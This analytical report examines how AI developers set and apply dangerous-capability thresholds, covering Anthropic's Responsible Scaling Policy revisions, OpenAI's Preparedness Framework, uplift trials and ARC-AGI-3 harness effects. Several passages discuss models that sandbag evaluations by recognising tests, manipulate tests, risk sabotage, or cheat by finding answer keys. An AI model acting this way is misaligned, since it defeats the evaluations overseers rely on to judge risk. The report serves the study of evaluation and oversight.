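To measure uplift directly, a developer can give two groups of people the same task and let only one group use the model. Both groups should get the same time, pay, instructions and internet access. The model should run without its usual refusals, since the developer wants to know what it could do for someone who got around them. Graders should not know which group produced the work.

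Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten novices with internet access score 30% on average, and ten who also have the model score 60%. The uplift ratio is 2. The developer announced beforehand that a ratio below 1.5 would be acceptable, a ratio above 3 would call for stronger safeguards, and anything in between would lead to more testing. If the scores have standard deviations of 15 and 20 points, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 3.0, so the true ratio could plausibly be in the acceptable range or as high as the upper threshold. With forty people in each group, the interval would shrink to about 1.7 to 2.4, and the developer could be confident that the model belongs in the middle range.

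A ratio has another weakness that adding participants would not fix. Nobody can score above 100%, so if the group without the model scores 40%, even a perfect model can produce a ratio of only 2.5, which is below the threshold of 3. A developer could keep the ratio down, deliberately or not, by choosing an easy task or recruiting able people. When scores are very low, the ratio can be high even if the model helps little. A rise from 2% to 7% gives a ratio of 3.5, although the people with the model still get almost everything wrong. It would be safer to set a threshold for the score itself as well as for the ratio.

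The developer must also decide what the group without the model may use. Gekker and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute risk from its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of the technology people already have. If that technology includes last year's AI models, each new model's marginal risk can stay small while absolute risk grows. For example, if five successive models each improve on the last by a factor of 1.4, the total uplift is about 5.4, but none would exceed 1.5 in a trial against its predecessor.

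In its first safety framework, Anthropic (2023) measured misuse risk against a baseline of search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models because it reasoned that every company could otherwise excuse a dangerous model by pointing to another company's.

### Anthropic's 50% line

That first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic based these loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. The company promised to pause training or delay release if a model's abilities got ahead of the safety measures for its level.

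A model could reach the third level either by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse or by showing early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic gave no number for the first, but set the threshold for the second at an aggregate success rate of 50% on a list of tasks.

A threshold based on a 50% success rate also requires a definition of success. According to IAPS, when Anthropic tested its Claude 3 models, the threshold was passing at least half of the tasks, and a model passed a task if it succeeded in one attempt out of ten.

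| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on its better tasks | 10%, on half of the tasks | 100%, on 49% of the tasks |
| Success rate on the rest | 0% | 0% |
| Average success rate | 5% | 49% |
| Verdict under the Claude 3 rule | Over the line | Under the line |

Model B is more capable, but only Model A meets the threshold. Counting a task as passed after one success in ten attempts makes sense for a system that can keep trying until something works. But a threshold based on the number of tasks passed this way ignores the difference between barely managing a task and never failing at it.

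IAPS also objected that nobody could easily translate the 50% line into a level of risk to society. Anthropic came to a similar view. It says in its policy's changelog that it had used self-replication as a trigger to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were. By October 2024 it no longer believed that the abilities it had originally described would call for the third level's safeguards. It turned the threshold, which was fairly easy to measure but had too little to do with the harm, into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation.

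The same month, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short of the first policy. It had replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Some of its evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Without these methods, an evaluation can miss much of what a model can do.

The first policy also required a safety margin large enough that a model could grow sixfold in scale before it became dangerous. Anthropic admitted that in one area its tests were not designed to establish this margin, because its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It judged that all these lapses had posed minimal risk. That may be so, but the missing elicitation made the model more likely to fail the tests, and a developer that benefits when its model fails should have noticed that kind of mistake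 first.

### Thresholds in words

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the 50% line with descriptions of capabilities. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. The other was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI development dramatically.

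These thresholds name their comparison groups and describe the feared harms much more directly than a list of autonomy tasks did. They don't define how much help is significant or how much acceleration is dramatic. Anthropic explained that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

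The company required itself to make a convincing case that a model was far enough below each threshold, rather than setting a cut score. If it could not make that case, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. This burden of proof matches the cost rule from the section on decision rules when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. But the requirement doesn't specify what counts as a convincing case, and a company under pressure to release a model could accept a weaker one.

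At first, Anthropic had an easier way to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, which was to test whether it could do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that can't do these surely can't replace a researcher. But success at them doesn't show that a model can, so once models succeed, evaluators have to test for the real threshold, which is much harder. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

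In March 2025, the company also dropped its 2023 policy's promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before training models of the level below. It argued that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into matching sets.

Anthropic released a third version of its policy in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July (Anthropic, 2026). The July text, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company cannot "presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the thresholds themselves became more detailed.

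For new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, a model now reaches the threshold if it can substitute for scarce experts. A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs could use such a model to do work that would require one of a few hundred leading specialists if the team had only the best AI models of 2023. Because the comparison is always with 2023 models, the baseline does not rise with each new generation.

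A model crosses the AI research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its normal pace for reasons plausibly related to automated research.

Anthropic defines twice the pace as two years' progress in one. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms, which together make a ninefold increase in what it calls effective scale. Two normal years bring an 81-fold increase, so a single year would have to bring the same to count as twice the pace. Even a 40-fold increase in a year would fall short, at about 1.7 times the normal pace.

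Under the July revision, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only brought progress back to its normal pace. For example, progress might have slowed to a threefold increase a year without AI's help, and AI might bring it back up to ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but the overall pace would be normal. Anthropic wants to catch the point at which AI begins to improve itself faster and faster, and a steady overall pace may continue without accelerating. The drawback is that a constraint such as a chip shortage could hide a very large contribution from AI. If the shortage ended, progress might pass the threshold with little warning.

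Anthropic says this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it has changed the wording twice since February. Frequent changes would normally be suspicious, but the company publishes each one with its reason, so outsiders can ask whether a model that falls below the threshold under the new wording would have crossed it under the old one. They will find it difficult to check the company's judgment on whether a model has crossed the threshold, because that requires estimating how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

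### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also defines its thresholds in words. It has two levels, High and Critical, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level* reproduces the definitions for cyber attacks. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". A High model needs security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use.

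A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

These definitions correspond closely to the harm, and a model couldn't meet them through a trick on a multiple-choice test, but it is harder to judge whether they have been met. Two experts with the same results could disagree about whether nine systems are "many", or whether a model needed human intervention if an engineer restarted it once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post from September 2026, explains Critical as the ability to do this without a person "guiding each step". That seems to allow a person to guide some steps, which the framework's wording does not. OpenAI was probably just simplifying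 the definition, but a model that needs occasional help would meet only the post's version.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It was still using the two labels in November, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows.

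Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, which are warning thresholds in the sense used earlier. This allows the critical level to be described in words that closely match the harm, while the alert threshold can be a score on a test.

| Framework | Ability | Comparison group | Number in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Early signs of self-replication | None | 50% success on listed tasks |
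| Anthropic, October 2024 | Automating AI research | An entry-level researcher | None |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automating AI research | All its research scientists and engineers | Cost within a factor of five, or twice the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, Critical level | Cyber attack | None | None |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is firmer and calls for measurable risk tiers. Raman and colleagues quote an earlier draft, from December 2024, under which developers would also state the conditions in which they would stop developing or deploying a model because its safeguards were insufficient. Measurability is only the first of Gekker and colleagues' requirements. The 50% threshold was also measurable, but Anthropic abandoned it because it did not track the danger.

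### A threshold on general ability

All these thresholds depend on somebody having foreseen the harm. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests an approach without that requirement, in which developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and go beyond each one only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would measure capability using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) dates the proposal to 30 November 2026.

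Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better prediction. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. To get the perplexity, you multiply these probabilities together, take the *n*-th root for a passage of *n* tokens, and divide 1 by the result. If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

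InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), drawing on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the measure's values are hard to compare between companies. One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign a passage a probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰. A model that divides it into 20 tokens has a perplexity of 8, and one that divides it into 30 has a perplexity of 4, though both predict the passage equally well. Companies could solve this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would also have to agree on a text that none of their models had trained on.

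Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a more serious problem, because two systems with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published so far, because they come from the company's internal code.

By Gekker and colleagues' standards, perplexity would be convenient to measure and, with a shared text, easy to resolve. But it is only weakly connected to any particular harm, so it would work better as a trigger for further tests than as the deciding test. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a general measure as such a trigger, requiring a full assessment once a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold or six months' worth of improvements in elicitation had accumulated. OpenAI's proposal also relies on more than the score. To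 go beyond the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can monitor its models reliably, which OpenAI says has become harder as they have grown more capable.

### Who judges a result the developer wants

Under Anthropic's current policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. When the company concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold, the policy requires a full outside review if the public version of its report leaves out important information. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic.

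The first condition is poorly chosen. An outside review is most valuable when a company has wrongly decided that its model is below the threshold, but the requirement does not apply in that case. Anthropic has partly closed this gap. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company, has been able to request an outside review of any risk report.

OpenAI's arrangements are also largely internal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may examine the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

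Like the company, the model itself may influence the result. In the imitation game, a machine's builders do their best to make it pass, but a model in a dangerous-capability evaluation might recognise that it is being tested and do worse than it could. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Asking more questions would not solve this problem, because the model could underperform on all of them. To rule out a capability, evaluators therefore need evidence that the model was trying, such as its performance after further training on similar tasks.

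## What happened when models approached those thresholds

Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly had to say whether a new model had crossed a threshold in their frameworks, and they often answered that they could not tell.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's verdict | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50% success on self-replication tasks | Below it | Nothing |
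| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic training to make chemical or biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Third-level safeguards |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | No definitive evidence, but treated as High | Safeguards for High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Treated as High as a precaution | Safeguards for High |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Doing all the work of an entry-level researcher | Not crossed, but hard to rule out | A published report on the risk of sabotage |
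| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Replacing scarce experts in making new chemical or biological weapons | Not crossed, with less confidence than before | Third-level safeguards continued |
| August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | "Cannot rule out" | Limits on internal work |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | Crossed | Full cyber abilities for a few testers only |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Both of Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds | Past the lower one, short of the higher one | Third-level safeguards continued |

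### A score with two meanings

In 2024, the argument was about the 50% threshold for self-replication. That May, Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) explained that the company had tried to specify in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk. The company hoped this would stop commercial pressure from loosening the standard, and accepted that the thresholds might be "somewhat crude or arbitrary".

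In its evaluation report on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic called the 50% score a "yellow line", a warning threshold above which it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. It called the capability itself a "red line". *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this confusing because the yellow-line tests sounded like the ones that had defined the third safety level itself.

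Claude 3 Opus scored below the line, so it did not yet matter whether the line was the capability threshold or a warning line. If the next model had scored 55%, a capability threshold would have required Anthropic to apply the third level's safeguards at once, while a warning line would have let the company investigate further and decide that they weren't required.

Anthropic's 2023 policy was ambiguous about its threshold for early signs of self-replication. One passage set the threshold at 50% success on the listed tasks, but the appendix listing them described the tests as "warning sign" evaluations and the five tasks as placeholders that would almost certainly change. One critic accused Anthropic of ignoring its own policy, then withdrew the charge in October 2024 after concluding that the text was ambiguous and did not contain the promise he had read into it. That month, Anthropic also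 acknowledged that the policy was unclear about whether the company could replace the placeholder tasks without amending it.

A precise cut score, such as 50%, is not enough if readers cannot tell what happens when a model scores 51%. Anthropic could easily have specified this while every model was still below the cut score. Instead, it removed the number and defined its thresholds in words, as the last section described. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the red lines had become more implicit, and that employees would now design the evaluations instead of running ones defined in advance.

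### Safeguards as a precaution

In May 2025, a model may have reached one of the reworded thresholds. Section 7.2 of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes how the company tested Claude Opus 4 on biological weapons. People planned how to acquire such weapons with and without the model's help, experts probed the model for dangerous knowledge, and other tests covered virology and ways of getting past the screening of DNA orders. Anthropic did not claim that the model definitely gave significant help to people with basic training, but it could not rule this out, so it applied the third level's safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

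OpenAI used almost the same reasoning two months later for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for a High rating, but it put the High safeguards in place. In February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* extended this approach to cyber attack, rating the coding model High as a precaution. The model was the company's first to launch with a High rating in that field.

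In all three cases the developer sensibly treated the model as capable until the evidence showed otherwise, and the safeguards were cheap enough for both companies to keep selling their models. The threshold also seems to have helped before any model reached it. Anthropic says that having to comply drove it to develop increasingly accurate classifiers.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Opus 4 without meeting its 2023 promise to define the fourth safety level first. Anthropic had dropped that promise two months earlier. Obsolete later added that the company had disclosed the change, though in a marked-up document linked from its version history page rather than on the page itself. When Opus 4 was released, the policy named the next capability thresholds, and Anthropic had tested the model for the more serious biological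 one, but it had not specified the full set of safeguards that would follow.

### The zone of ambiguity

A precautionary verdict is easier to defend if better evidence soon replaces it, which did not happen for biology. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity".

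A test can be useful for ruling out a danger but nearly useless for confirming one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of dangerous models would pass a quick virology test, but so would 60% of harmless ones, because much of the test covers textbook knowledge. Before the test, an evaluator gives a model a 20% chance of being dangerous.

| Result of the quick test | Chance that the model is dangerous |
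|---|---|
| Not yet known | 20% |
| Fail | 3% |
| Pass | 28% |

The test appears to work well as long as models fail it, because a fail is very reassuring. But a pass barely changes the evaluator's estimate of how dangerous a model is, so once all the models pass, she needs a test that harmless models would fail.

The obvious way to test whether models help novices is to put novices in a laboratory. Anthropic says it supported an extensive trial of this kind and that the results "remain ambiguous". It does not name the trial, but one that appeared the same month fits the description. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices tasks based on the steps for making a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the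 core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without.

These percentages are 4 of 77 people in the group with models and 5 of 76 in the comparison group. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The ratio of the two rates is about 0.8, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so the models might have made novices far less likely to finish or nearly three times as likely. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

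The results for individual tasks point the other way. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They added this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

The trial does show that access to mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists. The upper end of the interval for the group with models is only about 13%, which is notable given how well such models score on written virology questions. But "significantly help" might mean doubling a small chance of success, and the trial cannot rule that out. It is also weak evidence about 2026 models. Anthropic points out that more powerful models are available by the time such studies end, so a developer who waits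 for the laboratory result will be judging a model it has already replaced.

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Uncertainty about whether a model had crossed one was enough to justify Anthropic's own safeguards, but it was a weak argument for imposing them on anyone else.

### The higher biological threshold

Anthropic's current policy sets separate thresholds for known and new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, which its system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is still about helping people who have basic training. CB-2 is about replacing scarce experts, and it covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

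Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic judged under version 3 of the policy. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its system card, the new process puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but this conclusion required judgment calls because the model had reached the top of many of the concrete tests.

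On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier text was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new text requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists across the whole process. Anthropic describes the change as a clarification, but the two standards differ because a model can assist experts without being able to replace them.

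The difference in wording mattered two weeks later, when the system card for Mythos 5, *Claude Fable 5*, reported Anthropic's judgment that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The card calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and says that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That description comes closer to meeting the old wording of CB-2 than the new one. It doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold, which also depended on the kind of weapon and the scale of the harm, but Anthropic could have removed the suspicion by publishing a verdict under both wordings.

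Later verdicts relied partly on earlier ones. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not exceed Mythos 5's risk in this area, and so treated it as past CB-1 and short of CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 had likewise concluded that the model did not go beyond the company's most capable one. Relying on earlier verdicts is a sensible way to save work, since a weaker model should not need the full set of tests, but if the verdict on Mythos 5 was wrong, the verdict on Opus 5 is probably wrong too.

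MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for the same verdict on the next Mythos model. It found that most of Anthropic's case depended on experts and non-experts who worked with the model and found its strategic judgment, original ideas and technical guidance lacking. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Expert opinion may well be the best evidence available about a skill that only a few hundred people have, but experts can disagree widely, as the lecturers in Kassab and colleagues' exam study did even when judging a familiar kind of student.

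In September, Anthropic again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, between the two thresholds.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cyber attack, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first Critical model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began releasing a version with safeguards to customers. In November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, according to CNA.

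OpenAI resolved its doubt in less than a month, while Anthropic spent over nine months unable to settle the question about Opus 4. Part of the reason is probably that cyberattack skills are easier to test than biological ones. Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network hundreds of times and see whether it gets in. Testing whether a model helps people make a biological weapon requires participants, equipment and months of work, and nobody can run the most relevant experiment, which would be to make the weapon.

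The two companies also differed in whether they had set a threshold for cyber capabilities. Anthropic's 2024 policy listed cyber operations as a capability under assessment but not as a formal category, and version 3 no longer mentioned them. The June system card describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model Anthropic had tested on cyber tasks, but the policy had no cyber threshold for it to cross.

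### The dispute over version 3

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher, though that ability was getting harder to rule out. If Anthropic had judged that the model could, its policy would have required an "affirmative case", a document identifying the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them. Anthropic did not want to rely only on its subjective judgment, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. This was a good way to handle a doubtful result, since outsiders got much of what they would have received if the model had passed.

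Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed that threshold. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund describe the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the AI governance research centre GovAI that reflects their own views. The only threshold left for automated research was the higher one, a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case, and it withdrew its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place.

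That commitment had always had an exception. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic admitted the danger and pressed the US government to act. Under both versions, strong safeguards were the default and Anthropic needed a reason to weaken them. Under version 3, the company instead starts from the safeguards it can manage alone and adds the stronger ones if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

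Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, defended it on two grounds. The first is that attaching a drastic consequence to a threshold distorts the judgement of whether a model has crossed it. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, its policy would have required it to stop or slow down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

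Karnofsky also argues that the early commitments aimed at the wrong targets. Anthropic wrote down what would make the risk low without asking whether anyone could do it. Blocking dangerous biology questions proved difficult but possible, and staff across the company worked towards it. But it did not look possible to develop, within a couple of years, security that could stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Karnofsky says the sense of urgency then disappeared, because people could either gamble on long shots or improve security a little and hope the threshold was far off.

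The rule used earlier to set warning thresholds shows how much of his first argument holds even for an unbiased developer. If a miss causes a loss of 20 units, a developer should act when the probability of danger exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Response | Cost if the model is harmless | Share of the harm it prevents | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 1 | All | 5% |
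| Pause | 10 | All | 33% |
| Pause while competitors continue | 10 | One tenth | 83% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An honest developer in the zone of ambiguity, who thinks there is a 30% chance that its model is dangerous, should install the classifiers but not pause. A rule that requires both whenever danger cannot be ruled out will therefore be hard to follow at the higher levels. The higher thresholds also involve worse harms, which lowers the figures, so the table does not show that a pause is never justified.

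Critics focused on what happens to a promise when a company revises it because keeping it has become difficult. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), welcomed Anthropic's honesty in announcing the change before any model forced a decision. But he argued that people had relied on the commitments, and that breaking them makes such promises harder to trust in future. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as binding and resisted any change. Mowshowitz replied that their anger was how the policy was supposed to work, since nothing else would have punished a company for abandoning it.

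Anthropic employees also contributed to the impression that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz reproduces an exchange in which Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. After version 3 appeared, Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would stay there. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He had set up a prediction market on whether Anthropic's commitments would ever force it to pause, and by April 2026 the market put the probability at about zero.

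The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for making the promise. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thought the new version was an improvement and admitted that he and others had presented the old one as firmer than it was. He also wrote that "specifying crisp thresholds years in advance in a sensible way was extremely hard".

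They disagree mainly about the last row of the table. Karnofsky thinks competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity and, when the evidence is unclear, the public would see it as crying wolf. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign of danger and might have prompted others to act, in which case it would have prevented much more than a tenth of the harm. Mowshowitz worries that pointing to less careful competitors will become "a basically universal excuse to go forward". His worry is reasonable even if Karnofsky's estimate is right, because the company estimating how little a pause would achieve also wants to continue.

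Williams and Freund first viewed version 3 negatively but came to see it more favourably. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, which Anthropic believed would have left it unable to do safety research at the frontier. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return, which they think was the best choice. Anthropic offered public safety goals and regular risk reports, which also cover models used only inside the company when these pose significant extra risks.

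They still think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, although they had doubted that it would ever pause. They also worry that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent in return. They describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its reports.

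In a *Time* article quoted by Mowshowitz, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, liked the reports but raised another problem. He said that without a threshold, danger can grow gradually, and there may never be a moment that sets off an alarm.

### Cut score, test or consequence

The cut score caused problems mainly in 2024, when readers did not know whether a score of 50% called for safeguards or for more tests. A different number would not have helped. After 2024, Anthropic's main thresholds had no cut score, so later problems could hardly have come from one.

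The tests of whether a model could help novices with biology were weak. The quick tests could show that a model was below the threshold but not that it had crossed it, and the laboratory trial was too small and too slow. The planned response still worked well, because third-level safeguards were practical and Anthropic applied them without waiting for proof. Better tests would have mattered more for persuading other people than for Anthropic's own decision.

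At the higher thresholds, the required response was a larger problem than the test. Even with a perfect test, Anthropic would probably have rewritten its policy when a model crossed the threshold, instead of in February 2026, because it considered the required response impossible or pointless. The Astra case is consistent with this. OpenAI declared the highest level in its framework when it could still release the model by restricting access to some capabilities. One case cannot show that OpenAI would have stayed silent if the response had been a long halt.

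Removing the consequence makes an honest verdict easier, as Karnofsky says, but it also gives outsiders less reason to care about the verdict. A developer can partly avoid this by attaching smaller consequences to weaker evidence. Anthropic did so, in effect, when it published the sabotage report on Opus 4.6. Williams and Freund suggest others that would be fairly easy to adopt, such as requiring the board's approval before releasing models above a certain capability, or committing to a minimum number of staff for safety goals. A policy could make such steps automatic whenever the company cannot rule a capability out, and reserve more burdensome ones for when it has good evidence of the capability. The company would then have little to gain from denying its doubts, and critics could check whether it had done what it said.

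## Why thresholds set on benchmarks fail

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Developers use benchmarks for serious decisions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that benchmark results inform the company's decisions under its Preparedness Framework. Anyone can check whether a score of 82% passes a threshold of 80%, but a model can have more than one score on the same benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had two very different ones on the day OpenAI released it in September 2026.

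### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games run by the ARC Prize foundation. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover each game's rules and goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A harness is the software that manages a model's tools, memory and attempts during a test. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

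| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting hardly affected the score with the Provider Adapter, but it changed the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, where the model did worse with a little reasoning than with none.

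OpenAI had run into the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with a test on which its models did badly. But its commercial products already use the two settings it enabled, and ARC Prize later measured a similar effect with Astra.

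Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage did this. In a like-for-like comparison, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prints 99.9% beside 7.8% and mentions Astra's different settings in a footnote.

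ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result because the Standard harness compares companies' models under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability should use the Provider Adapter or a stronger harness, because an attacker will use whatever works. If somebody had set a threshold of "85% on ARC-AGI-3" without naming the harness, OpenAI could truthfully have reported either that Astra passed or that it failed.

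### What to do about cheating

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a set of tasks. It solves four honestly, fails three, and cheats on the other three by finding the answer key. Its success rate is 40% if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 57% if she discards those attempts, and 70% if she counts them as successes. With a cut score of 50%, whether the model passes depends on how she counts cheating, which the cut score doesn't specify.

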